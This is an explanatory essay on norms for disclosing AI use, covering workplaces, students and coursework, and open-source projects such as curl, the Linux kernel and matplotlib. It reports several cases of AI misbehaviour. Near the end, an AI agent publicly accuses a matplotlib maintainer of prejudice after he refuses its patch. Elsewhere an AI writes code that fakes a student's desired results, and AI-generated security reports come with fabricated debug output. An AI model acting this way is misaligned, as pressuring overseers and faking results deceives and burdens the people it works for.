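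Suspicion would not solve the problem either, because honest users also suffer once people stop believing a signal, as with camera glasses. From the ratings in the "either" row of the table, Zhu and Molnar calculate that participants put the chance that AI had written the email at about 19%. If people thought it was 50%, the same calculation would give an unlabelled email a rating of about −0.28, even if the sender had written every word. The people who paid to punish AI users were already suspicious in this way. They took more from workers who reported using no AI than from workers whose records showed they had used none.

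### Concealment at work

Interviews give a better idea of why people keep quiet about using AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 professionals, including a trainee solicitor, an accountant and an astrophysicist, held between December 2024 and January 2025. All used AI at work at least weekly, and none worked for an organisation that banned it.

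Several feared disapproval. The trainee solicitor thought it best not to "agitate" older colleagues by telling them about a faster method. A cybersecurity engineer believed that everyone at work used AI but "no one is saying it to each other", because the company's policy was still a draft. A data analyst had assumed that only junior staff used it, and was surprised to find that his boss did too. A social media manager didn't tell a colleague that he had used AI to fix her spreadsheet, and said she thought he was "a genius".

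Others hid the signs of AI out of professional pride. A university lecturer avoided words such as "delves" and "leverage", which his university's guidance listed as signs that a student had used AI. Xia and colleagues distinguish concealment, which comes from fear of stigma, from critique, their term for rewriting AI's text because people think it isn't good enough. The recipient can't tell the two apart, since neither leaves a visible trace of AI.

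Some participants had nothing to hide and found the subject dull. A professor of digital business said she wouldn't discuss AI with colleagues any more than Google or Excel. This complicates the idea of a trap, because silence can also mean that a practice has become ordinary. Colleagues can't tell whether silence reflects shame or boredom, and they may assume that nobody is using AI.

*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) explains that freelancers have a particular reason to hide AI use from clients, because public reviews determine how much work they get. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a study of interviews that an AI conducted with workers, found that they did not treat all AI use as a problem. They cared whether a message still sounded like them and whether they could defend it as their own. They also admitted things to the AI interviewer that they kept from managers and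 clients, though people who volunteer to talk to an AI are probably more comfortable with AI than most.

Silence about AI use also makes it harder for colleagues to learn from each other. Xia's interviewees discovered many of the best uses of AI through colleagues, and team members who hide their methods can't teach them to each other or catch each other's mistakes. AI may also reduce contact between colleagues. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that using AI for work tasks made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help.

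### Whether the penalty is fading

If the penalty depended only on AI being unfamiliar, it should have shrunk by now. Atlassian also surveyed 1,006 office workers and found that 94% used AI at work and nearly 80% said they were open about it with managers and colleagues. These figures seem to conflict with the interviews from early 2025 and with an older Microsoft and LinkedIn report, cited by Xia and colleagues, in which 53% of employees did not disclose their AI use to employers. Office workers may have become more open since. But people can tell a manager that they use AI without saying which emails it wrote, and those who hide their use may also hide it in a survey.

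Atlassian's participants penalised the sender who disclosed AI use, even though almost all office workers were using AI. Knowing that others use it may therefore not be enough to remove the penalty, which fits Bicchieri's caution about campaigns that rely on telling people what others do.

Workplace culture may matter more. Atlassian's participants at companies that celebrate AI use hardly thought the AI user lazy and considered them more efficient than a colleague who didn't mention using AI. That fits Reif's finding about managers who use AI often. However, Atlassian didn't assign people to workplaces at random, and AI enthusiasts may seek out companies that celebrate AI use. Atlassian also sells software with AI features, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that leaders should celebrate AI.

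Other recent studies give little sign that the penalty for using AI is declining. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had written it or helped write it, and that several methods of reducing the effect failed. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and younger participants penalised AI use more. This is evidence against the expectation that the penalty will disappear as younger generations replace older ones. None of these studies repeated the same test over several years, which would be needed to measure a trend.

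### Workslop

Some of the hostility at work comes from "workslop", AI output that looks like finished work but has too little substance to be useful, so the recipient has to do the job the sender skipped. The coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford University introduced the word in the Harvard Business Review in September 2025. In their survey of 1,150 American employees, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. Recipients estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with, on average.

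BetterUp estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, and at more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The larger figure is the smaller one multiplied by twelve months and by 41% of the workforce, so it depends entirely on people's memory of how long they spent. They also had to guess whether AI had produced the work, and may have blamed it for some ordinary bad writing. BetterUp sells coaching to companies that want their staff to work better, so it has an interest in a large number. The term it coined has spread anyway, probably because office workers recognised the experience.

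*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), a survey of nearly a thousand people, gives better evidence of the complaint itself. About one in five respondents described AI moving work to the recipient, who had to check claims, cut unnecessary text or redo the task. One objected to a colleague who "makes me do more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it". Another complained of people who answered questions by asking an AI and sending back the result, which the questioner could have done alone.

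Workslop shifts effort to the recipient, as spam does, but the sender is a colleague who will need the recipient's goodwill in future. Informal sanctions should therefore work better than they did against Canter and Siegel. Respondents said that repeated incidents changed how they judged the sender's later work. One writer whom Xia and colleagues interviewed teased coworkers who had pasted a question into ChatGPT, and keeping it light made it easier for her to continue.

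### The manners on offer

Etiquette writers have begun to turn such complaints into rules. The Irish Times' *Rules of AI etiquette* (2026) lists three in its headline: being upfront, checking accuracy and not burdening people with workslop. This kind of advice often treats disclosure and checking as parts of one duty, but a sender can do either without the other.

Fourteen respondents in the co-worker survey complained about colleagues who sent unchecked AI text with a warning that the reader should verify it. One felt these colleagues were "subcontracting the work to ME!" Such a warning is honest, but it leaves the checking to the recipient. A sender who checks everything and doesn't mention AI saves the recipient that work, though a partner or client might still want to know that AI was used.

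*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research assistant designed to put verification ahead of disclosure, for people who work on public policy. The assistant links its claims to pages in World Bank reports and declines to answer when the reports don't support an answer. More than 2,200 professionals in 116 countries used it during the trial. Readers can check a claim through its link, which a note saying "written with AI" doesn't let them do. Links like these work for factual documents but not for messages such as apologies, which have no source to cite.

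The rule against sending what you would not read yourself is aimed at long or empty messages, whether or not AI wrote them. It resembles Marx's principle that nobody should impose burdens on people who can't control them, and Hambridge's advice to trim quoted messages. It relies on senders to judge their own patience fairly. The rule has less force when the recipient gets an AI to summarise the message, since a long text may then pass between two people without either reading it.

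Sarah Newman of Harvard University's metaLAB, who worked with Tai on the confession box, suggests imagining a conversation instead. If you would not be comfortable telling your partner that AI wrote your wedding vows, you should not use it to write them. Newman's test doesn't require senders to disclose that they used AI, so they can pass it without facing the penalty for disclosure. But it won't work on people who would feel no embarrassment. The workers in *The Fabricated Front* applied a similar test when they asked whether they could defend a message as their own.

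Bianca Wylie, who runs workshops on AI etiquette and so stands to gain from demand for it, thinks organisations should work out rules of this kind themselves. In *It's Not Illegal, But It's Rude* (In the Meantime), Wylie argues that technology companies should not set the norms because they don't suffer from the friction their products cause. Telephone companies did suffer somewhat from bad manners, since rude callers wasted their operators' time. A company that sells an AI writing tool loses nothing when a recipient spends an hour on a useless report.

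### Whether senders should always say

One argument against a general duty to disclose is that AI will become as ordinary as a spell-checker, which nobody mentions. Once most messages have had some help, recipients will learn nothing from a label on every one. The duty would also fall mainly on people who are already honest, and Schilke and Reimann warn that it penalises those who comply. If Acar and colleagues are right, women and older workers would be penalised more than others for complying.

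Tai and Claessens both told the Associated Press that AI could be justified for someone whose partner speaks another language, or for someone with dyslexia. A disclosure rule would also require these people to reveal a difficulty that the tool was helping them overcome. Glikson and Asscher found that recipients of apologies were more forgiving of translation and grammar correction, which suggests that many people already make this exception.

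The reply is that a personal message conveys more than its words. Zhu and Molnar explain this with signalling theory, the idea that a signal is more believable when it is hard to fake. A handwritten apology shows remorse better than a text does because it takes time the writer could have spent on something else. AI removes most of that effort, so a fluent apology no longer shows that the sender spent time thinking about what they did. On this view, AI is unlike a spell-checker, which leaves the thinking to the writer.

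The two arguments conflict less if the rule depends on what a message is for. Givi and colleagues cite research on messages from companies, in which people objected to AI most when they expected personal effort, such as a boss's sympathy after a tragedy, and much less in routine announcements. A colleague who needs a meeting time or a correct figure loses little if AI wrote the sentence and somebody checked it, but a friend who receives condolences may lose most of what the message was supposed to give.

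A message written with AI can also take a lot of effort. Someone writing to a partner in a second language may spend an hour with an AI getting one sentence to mean what they intend, while someone else may type "so sorry for your loss" in three seconds without help. Recipients can't see how long a message took, but they can see whether it mentions something only the sender would know, and Givi and colleagues advise adding such details to any AI draft.

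## Students and AI in coursework

Teachers who set an essay want evidence that the student can think, much as people who receive a letter of condolence want evidence that the sender cares. Teachers also expect students to learn from the writing itself. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, partway through the school year, it could already produce a passable essay, and students began using it before most schools had a rule about it.

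### How many students use AI, and for what

The share of American teenagers who said they had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024, according to The New York Times' *More Than Half of Teens Use Chatbots for Schoolwork* (2026). *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed in autumn 2025 had used a chatbot for schoolwork. Some of the increase from 26% to 54% comes from asking about chatbots in general rather than only ChatGPT.

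British undergraduates took up generative AI faster. Freeman (2025), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, found that the share using it for assessed work had risen from 53% to 88% in a year. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, found that the share was 94% in a December 2025 survey of 1,054 full-time students.

Most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or AI companion, and by 13 nearly three-quarters have used a chatbot. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports these figures from the advocacy group Common Sense Media.

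Gallup ran the widest survey, which covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that almost 40% of young Brazilians used AI every day, against about 35% in Japan and Italy and 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain. Nearly half of the young people in those last three countries had used it no more than a few times in the past month.

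| Who answered | Schoolwork | Advice, company or support |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 13–17 (McClain and colleagues) | 54% | 16% for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
| People aged 15–22 in 16 countries (Gault) | 82% looked up information, for any purpose | 68% for advice, 33% as a companion |
| British undergraduates (Stephenson and Armstrong) | 94% for assessed work | 15% for friendship, company, advice or loneliness |

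The figures in the last column vary widely, partly because the survey questions differed. "Advice" can include help choosing a phone, but the British question listed it beside loneliness. The JED Foundation, a mental health group, surveyed 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17 and found, according to NPR, that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious. The two uses can be hard to separate. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would survive.

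Schoolwork is the better-established use. In the Digital Wellness Lab's survey of nearly 2,850 teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France, *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, learning and research ranked first among uses of AI in all three countries.

### What students think is acceptable

Students use AI widely but still disagree about which uses are fair. Stephenson and Armstrong asked students what they had done with AI for assessed work and what they thought acceptable. They found that 61% had asked AI to explain a concept, and 58% thought this acceptable. A quarter had edited AI text and put it in their work, and 23% approved. Only 12% had included AI text directly, up from 3% two years earlier, and 15% approved.

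The average gap between the share of students who approve of a use of AI and the share who use it that way shrank from 16 percentage points in 2024, when approval was higher, to four in 2026, although the list of uses changed in between. This could mean that students are acting on their principles or that they have adjusted their principles to what they do. Almost all students use AI for something, but no single use has the approval of two-thirds of them.

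These answers give students' own opinions, not what they believe other students approve of. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 59% of American teenagers thought that students at their school regularly used chatbots to cheat, and about a third thought it happened very often. Only one in ten said they did all or most of their own schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Both figures can be right, since cheating once a month doesn't amount to most of anyone's schoolwork, and the teenagers may not agree on what cheating is. But anyone who believes that most classmates cheat has less reason to avoid it. One British student complained of classmates "scoring higher for not even doing their own work".

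### Bans, instructors' rules and graded scales

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban that May. A block on the school network doesn't reach a phone or a laptop at home, where pupils do their homework.

Universities mostly let instructors decide how students could use AI. Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Wording Matters*, collected 694 documents on AI from 101 highly ranked American universities, and every university had at least one that referred students to their instructor. This makes sense, because a course on reading and writing loses its point if AI summarises the texts, while a course that prepares people for office work may need to teach them to use AI well. But a student who takes five courses may have five rules to remember, as Baronchelli warned. The typical university in the collection had six documents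 from four offices. Computing services stressed confidential data, while integrity offices stressed penalties.

Other institutions adopted graded scales. The AI Assessment Scale, for example, has five levels, from no AI through help with planning to free use, and teachers assign a level to each task. A scale gives students more guidance than "ask your instructor", but teachers can't use it to find out whether a student who was allowed to plan an essay with AI also had AI write it. Corbin and colleagues, cited in *Wording Matters*, call this reliance on unenforceable rules an "enforcement illusion".

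### Why detection made a weak sanction

In April 2023 the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin added a tool that claimed to recognise AI writing, and many teachers could now see an estimate of the percentage of each essay that was AI-written. These detectors look for statistical patterns such as predictable wording, which people writing in a second language also tend to use. In 2023 Stanford researchers found that seven detectors wrongly labelled as AI-written an average of 61% of the essays in a set written for an English-language test. OpenAI withdrew its own detector that July because it was not accurate enough. Some later detectors make far fewer mistakes, but even a small error rate causes problems.

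Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. A detector that catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 2% of the honest essays will flag 98 in all, of which 18, or nearly one in five, are honest. If students learn to reword AI text and the detector catches only 20, it will still flag the same 18 honest essays, which will then make up almost half of those flagged. Evasion therefore makes each accusation less believable, as well as letting cheats escape.

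In many courses, even a perfect AI detector couldn't show whether a student broke the rules. It could show that AI wrote a paragraph, but not whether the course allowed that, and it would miss a student who got every idea from a chatbot and wrote the sentences themselves.

Teachers interviewed for *Wording Matters* had mostly given up on proving that students had used AI. One said that the university discouraged detectors and that it was "just sort of a trust situation". Another relied on personal judgment, and a third admitted that their sense of what AI writing looks like might be biased. When one teacher confronted students, some confessed, some denied it, and some accepted a failing grade without replying. In earlier research that Mehreen and colleagues review, accused students collected old drafts and screen recordings to clear their names.

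In Britain, 42% of students said the risk of an accusation made them less likely to use AI, down from 53% a year earlier. Some honest students worry too. One told Stephenson and Armstrong of avoiding certain words in essays in case they "flag up as AI", and another worried constantly despite never having used AI for an assignment. Unlike a telephone company that cut off a customer for swearing at an operator, a teacher usually can't be sure of punishing the right person.

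### How the wording of a rule changes behaviour

If teachers can't reliably detect AI use, they depend on students to be open about it. Mehreen and colleagues wanted to know which rules encourage this openness. They read 150 documents from their collection by hand and found nine recurring rules, then used AI agents to search the whole collection for those rules. A researcher checked 342 of the agents' labels and agreed with 331, but nobody checked how many passages the agents had missed.

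The team then interviewed 20 students and 20 teachers for 45 to 60 minutes each. Each person chose three or four of the nine rules as relevant, confusing or hard to follow. Five rules produced the clearest differences.

| Rule | Universities with it, of 101 | What the interviews suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Ask your instructor before using AI | 101 | More work for teachers of large classes; some students would rather not ask |
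| You answer for errors in AI output | 98 | Students accepted this, and several already checked |
| Disclose any use of AI | 96 | Easy to follow, but a short note tells a teacher little |
| Unacceptable use brings penalties | 87 | Fear among students; teachers doubted they could prove a case |
| Passing off AI work as your own is dishonest | 77 | Some students hid their use |

The rules on dishonesty and errors could apply to the same essay, but students reacted to them differently. One student discussing the rule on dishonesty said, "I pretend not to use it," and expected a teacher to think that anyone who admitted using AI was lazy and to mark them down. Adults at work face much the same penalty. When discussing the rule on errors, students talked about checking. One said the responsibility "falls back on you, because you're the one submitting it". One teacher already marked whatever a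 student submitted, regardless of whether a mistake came from the student or the AI.

Asking permission also carried risks that universities may not have foreseen. One student did not ask because the answer might be no while everyone else kept using AI, and because asking might draw attention to classmates.

Students were most willing to disclose when the teacher accepted AI and also gave clear instructions for crediting it. One student remembered an instructor who encouraged AI and asked only for correct citations, and in that class acknowledging AI felt like ordinary coursework. Another teacher with this attitude treated it as a minor matter when students forgot. Both acceptance and clear instructions seem necessary. Without instructions, students have to guess how much to report, even if the teacher accepts AI. Requiring disclosure while plainly disapproving of AI asks students to admit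 to something the teacher thinks is wrong.

This finding is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on what a few people remembered, and nobody assigned different wordings to different classes and counted the disclosures, which would be fairly easy to do. Four teachers also complained that when students do disclose, a sentence saying "I used ChatGPT" doesn't show what they used it for or how much it contributed. Students disliked having to mark every AI passage or hand over a whole chat. A short form that asks which tasks AI helped with might suit both groups.

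### Shame among computing students

Classmates may disapprove of AI use that a teacher accepts. Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck in a Spiral*, interviewed 19 undergraduates in computing and related subjects at four American research universities between July and November 2025. Trained undergraduates conducted the interviews, because students might not speak freely to a professor. They asked how comfortable participants felt telling various people about their AI use and what had happened when someone saw them using it, but didn't ask directly about shame or guilt.

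Most of the students hid their use of AI. They closed the tab, switched to another when a professor walked past, or dimmed the screen. Eight of the 19 would tell close friends, or people who already used AI openly. One woman said she quietly judged classmates when she saw ChatGPT on their screens, so she would not use it in front of strangers. Another student described a whole class shaming a teacher who had used AI to come up with ideas.

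Psychologists often distinguish guilt, which concerns something a person did and moves them to put it right, from shame, which concerns the kind of person they are and moves them to hide. The computing students described both, but their accounts fit shame better. They called themselves lazy, or frauds who weren't really programmers, and kept using AI because the next deadline was close. One described a cycle of using it, feeling ashamed, resolving to stop and then having to turn in another assignment. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that shame affected whether students let others see their AI use much more than whether they used it.

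So disapproval may only be making students better at hiding their AI use. It also did harm when a student who was embarrassed about struggling avoided the office hours of a professor who could have helped, and asked AI instead.

Hamilton and colleagues suggest that so much hiding may lead to pluralistic ignorance, though they didn't ask students to estimate how common AI use was. Their evidence also qualifies the finding about disclosure, because students hid their AI use and thought of it as cheating even in courses that allowed it. This may be because a note to the teacher at the end of an assignment is private, while other students can see a chatbot on a laptop screen. Clear attribution rules may therefore lead students to tell teachers about their AI use long before they tell one another.

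### Deciding alone

Graduate students are in a harder position because they are also researchers and often work where no course rules apply. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) held hour-long interviews with 36 graduate students at one large American university between May and September 2025. Of the 36, 15 spoke English as a foreign language and 35 used AI.

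Sixteen mentioned the lack of any policy as a risk, and 17 mentioned stigma. The two problems made each other worse. Someone who expects disapproval needs to know the rules before admitting to using AI, and where there are no rules it is safest to keep quiet. One doctoral student told people in a bar about translating with AI, but said little about using it for code in the lab, where the group hardly discussed the subject. Another compared being known as a ChatGPT user to wearing "a scarlet letter", because colleagues might doubt whose ideas they were hearing.

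Each student had to work out privately what counted as their own work, which errors mattered and whom to tell, and to do so again when something went wrong. One relied so heavily on ChatGPT for statistical programming that they forgot how to set up a basic table of data. They later found that the AI had written a function that simply generated the results they wanted to see. They cut back, and said that new lab guidelines helped, though these also brought "fear or stigma". Having rules written by someone else meant they had to police themselves less.

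The study did not compare departments with and without a policy, so it can't show that a policy would have made the others more open. People who volunteer for an hour's conversation about AI may also have thought about it more than most. But the study does show that when a department says nothing, many students guess at the strictest likely opinion and hide their AI use accordingly, so they aren't left free to do as they like.

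Nine of the 15 non-native speakers made a separate argument, that AI helped them compete in a system that depends on good English. One, a doctoral student from Burma, likened ChatGPT to a calculator or a statistics program. As with Marx's letters and postcards, most of the dispute is over which comparison to use. If AI is like a calculator, a researcher can use it and mention it in the methods section, but if it is like a ghostwriter, using it is fraud.

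### Where students have written the rules

The Burmese student is also one of the few students documented as leading a department towards a rule. They put screenshots of their ChatGPT use in the methods section of a qualifying paper, which they described as the first in the department to cite it. Some professors objected, and one who would not accept the method left the examining board. The student was then setting up a committee of international students and professors to draft a policy that would let people use AI if they said how they had used it and could answer any question about the result. Viana and colleagues don't report whether the department adopted a policy.

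Boston University had already gone further. In the first months of 2023, students in Wesley Wildman's course on data and ethics drafted a policy, which the Faculty of Computing and Data Sciences adopted. It required students to credit AI whenever they used it, even for ideas, and to attach the exchange. It also told instructors to mark declared AI work from a lower baseline. That may be fair to students who work unaided, but it penalizes others for being honest about using AI. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether the policy led students there to disclose more.

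Stanford University's honour code, which students wrote in 1921, kept teachers from supervising exams. In spring 2023, the undergraduate senate rejected a trial of supervision that a committee of students and staff had proposed. The Faculty Senate voted to allow supervision anyway, and within days the students accepted the trial. The committee had started work before ChatGPT existed, so the dispute was about cheating in general. It shows that students who help write a rule have limited influence over it when the faculty can override them.

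There is no evidence on peer campaigns about AI in coursework, though the college drinking campaigns are an obvious model. Students in a class could report anonymously what they use AI for, which uses they think are acceptable and how they expect their classmates to answer, and then see the results. This could relieve students who are ashamed of asking a chatbot to explain a concept. It could also backfire if the results showed that pasting in AI text was more common than students had thought. Hamilton and colleagues similarly recommend that instructors work out the AI policy with their classes, but they have not tested this.

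### Whether habits or exams will decide

Today's students will soon be the staff, but they do not have much of a shared practice that could become the adult norm, as some expect it to. In Britain, 68% of students think people need to be able to use AI effectively to thrive, and fewer say each year that a ban or discouragement by their university puts them off. But a third rely mainly on traditional sources, a little over a third mainly on AI, and the rest use both equally. They disagree about most uses and judge each other for them. Young people lead only if adults change because of them, and office workers are not waiting to learn from students, since they took up AI at the same time. The habit students are learning most thoroughly may be concealing their AI use, which plenty of their future colleagues also do.

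The other view is that the norm will follow assessment, because teachers grade coursework, whereas nobody graded teenagers' text messages. In Britain, 65% of students say assessment has changed a lot in response to AI, up from 56% a year earlier. Stephenson and Armstrong describe universities that moved to take-home exams during the pandemic and then returned to the exam hall, at least at first, as worries about AI grew. Some now set tasks that exclude AI as well as tasks that require it.

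Supervised exams can show whether students are using AI, which detection could not, because the invigilator can see what they are doing. One teacher in *Wording Matters* asked how to tell whether a student has thought critically, and an oral exam is better still for that. But giving 200 students 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. Exams are also poor at testing the skills that long essays and projects develop, such as revising an argument over several weeks. A few British students also complained that their exams had become harder, with no extra help.

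Having students do some work without AI may protect their learning as well as help catch cheats. Stephenson and Armstrong summarise a study of medical students diagnosing virtual patients, in which those who had AI support and feedback from lecturers did best. Those who had AI alone scored lowest and were the most confident. Students who work with AI alone can't be relied on to notice what they aren't learning, so they may be happy with a habit that is bad for them.

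The second view seems stronger wherever a grade depends on the work and a teacher can watch it being done. It hardly applies to private study, such as asking a chatbot to explain a lecture, where students' habits will probably prevail. Supervised exams might also make it easier to discuss how students use AI at home. If an essay written at home counts for less, a teacher has less reason to suspect fraud, and a student risks less by saying how they wrote it. But the student might also lose interest in writing an essay that counts for less.

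## Open-source projects, Wikipedia and research publishing

Wikipedia, scientific conferences and open-source software projects (whose code anyone may use and try to improve) accept work from strangers and rely largely on volunteers to check it. For decades, the effort of producing a contribution limited how many they received. Few people were willing to spend two days tracing a fault in a program, and those who did were usually serious. AI has removed much of that effort, but the same volunteers still have to check the work.

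### Minutes to write, hours to check

The best record of the change comes from Daniel Stenberg, who often writes about curl, the project he founded. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and televisions, with perhaps 30 billion copies in all. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that each security report takes three or four of the team's seven members between 30 minutes and three hours each, and that some of them have only about three hours a week for curl.

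Suppose somebody spends five minutes asking an AI to find a security flaw in curl and pasting the answer into the project's form. If three maintainers each spend an hour on the report, checking it takes three hours. A report based on two working days of searching by hand would take them just as long to check, but one person could send only two or three of those a week. With AI, that person could send nearly a hundred reports in a day, and checking them would take almost 300 hours.

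The team also finds fewer real flaws for the time it spends, because fewer reports are true. Stenberg told FOSDEM, a conference of open-source developers, that about one report in six used to describe a real flaw and that the figure had fallen to one in 20 or 30, as Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI*. At three hours a report, the time spent per real flaw would have risen from about 18 hours to between 60 and 90.

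Companies that scan their own software have the same problem. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each came to $128,000 of engineers' time, before any fixes. Contrast sells security products, so it may have chosen a dramatic case, but the labour would cost far more than the scan even if most findings took three minutes. As with spam, sending reports costs far less than dealing with them, but maintainers can't simply filter out a report that may be true.

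### curl and the end of its bug bounty

From 2019 curl paid people who found security flaws, and by 2026 it offered from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025 this "bug bounty" had uncovered 81 real flaws and paid out a little over $90,000. The payments also gave people a reason to submit whatever an AI told them. One report in May 2025 described an attack on curl in convincing detail and included output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function the report blamed did not exist.

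Stenberg tried several ways to discourage such reports. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree. HackerOne, the website that handled the reports, lowers the reputation score of people who send bad ones, but new users have no reputation to lose.

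In January 2026, after seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, Stenberg announced the end of curl's bug bounty, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. The project stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne on 1 February, then returned to the site in March without payments. By April the invented reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of reports confirmed as real flaws at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before AI.

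Better AI tools are a likelier cause of the rise in report quality than the end of the bounty, since maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same rise. Bounties did not fully explain the bad reports either. A developer in his FOSDEM audience described a 600% increase at a project that had never paid for reports.

Accurate reports turned out to be a greater burden than false ones. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his working hours, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026) in *26th May 2026*. In October about ten a day arrived for several days in a row. Opponents of AI told him to ignore them. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replied that refusing to fix a real flaw because an AI had found it would betray curl's users. He couldn't dismiss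 even the trivial ones, because the international catalogue of security flaws has an appeals process, and if curl declined to list a real flaw, somebody else would.

From 26 October, the curl project therefore asked people to post reports of low or medium severity in public, where anyone could help assess them. Reports of serious flaws stayed private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. He thought the total work would not shrink, but that more people might share it.

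That November, a scanning service that curl had asked to join, run by the AI company Anthropic, sent 45 reports in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five as security flaws, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, judged the reports to be of high quality but thought they classed bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Nearly two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing, and he was wondering whether to stay with the service.

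Most of these reports would meet the usual rule of AI etiquette, that people should check what they send. The rule protects a colleague from a bad report, but it doesn't help much when there are too many good ones. Stenberg still finds the individual reports annoyingly long. curl's current policy asks people to explain themselves briefly in their "own human voice", and on his blog he calls it rude to drop a wall of AI text into a conversation.

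### Bans, labels and signatures

Open-source projects have disagreed about whether to accept AI-written code at all. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned it in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethics. The emulator QEMU followed in June 2025 on narrower grounds. Like many projects, QEMU asks contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code. Its developers reasoned that nobody could honestly certify this for AI output while the output's copyright status was unsettled.

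The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the operating system, uses the same certificate but reached the opposite conclusion. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. A human must review all the AI's code and check its licence before signing, and takes full responsibility for the result. Levin wrote the document's first version in December 2025, after maintainers agreed on the approach at their annual summit.

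That version also required contributors to label AI-assisted code with a line beginning "Assisted-by" that gave the AI tool's name and version. The kernel developer Jonathan Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for the label. Developers could find code written with a particular model if a court ruled against that model over copyright, or if it proved prone to a certain kind of security mistake. He would not guess whether the label would ever be useful for either purpose.

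The label lasted less than a year. In July 2026 the maintainer Christian Brauner complained that it had turned the kernel's history into free advertising for AI companies. Jakub Kicinski (2026), who agreed, had already set his software to delete the labels. Corbet circulated a shorter version, "Assisted-by: LLM" (for large language model), and asked whether it would persuade people to stop deleting them. David Hildenbrand (2026) cared more about how much of the work the AI had done, and joked that one label might read "everything and I have no clue what any in here does".

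At the October summit the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) described this as a proposal, while Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) treated it as settled and quoted Torvalds, who founded Linux, calling a ban on AI "utterly stupid". By early November the attribution section had gone from the documentation. According to the news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how contributors produced their code, but they expect to find this in the covering letter, which reviewers read, instead of in the permanent record.

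LPAR, a critical blog, objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether AI introduced a defect. It also warns that mixing unlabelled AI code into the kernel could make the licence that keeps Linux free unenforceable in the United States, though it concedes that the law isn't settled. The first objection is stronger, because identifying such defects was half of the original case for the label. Still, a record with gaps where maintainers had deleted labels would have been of little use for tracing defects.

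The kernel project kept a stricter rule for bugs that AI finds. The person using the AI must try to reproduce the bug, write a fix and test it, and must say if any of this proved impossible. According to the documentation, an AI that can find a bug can nearly always fix it. The rule applies even to honest, well-meant reports, and it gives the sender some of the work that maintainers would otherwise do.

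Smaller projects have mostly required contributors both to label AI use and to take responsibility for the work. NumPy's *AI Policy* requires contributors to disclose AI use, understand their code well enough to explain it, and write the descriptions of it themselves. SunPy's *AI usage* tells contributors not to treat maintainers as the main filter for AI's mistakes. Numba's *AI Tool Use Policy* allows any tool as long as there is "a human in the loop" who has read everything before asking for a review, and webpack's *AI Usage Policy* has the same rule in nearly the same words. Baronchelli worried that universities would copy one another's rules, and software projects do. Copying saves volunteers time, but a dozen similar policies may reflect one group's judgment.

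### A refused patch in matplotlib

Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts, also required a human in the loop. In February 2026 an AI agent submitted a small speed improvement from an account called crabby-rathbun, under the name MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on a computer without constant instructions. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission. The agent replied with a link to an 11 February post on its own blog that accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". It added, "Judge the code, not the coder," according to Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*.

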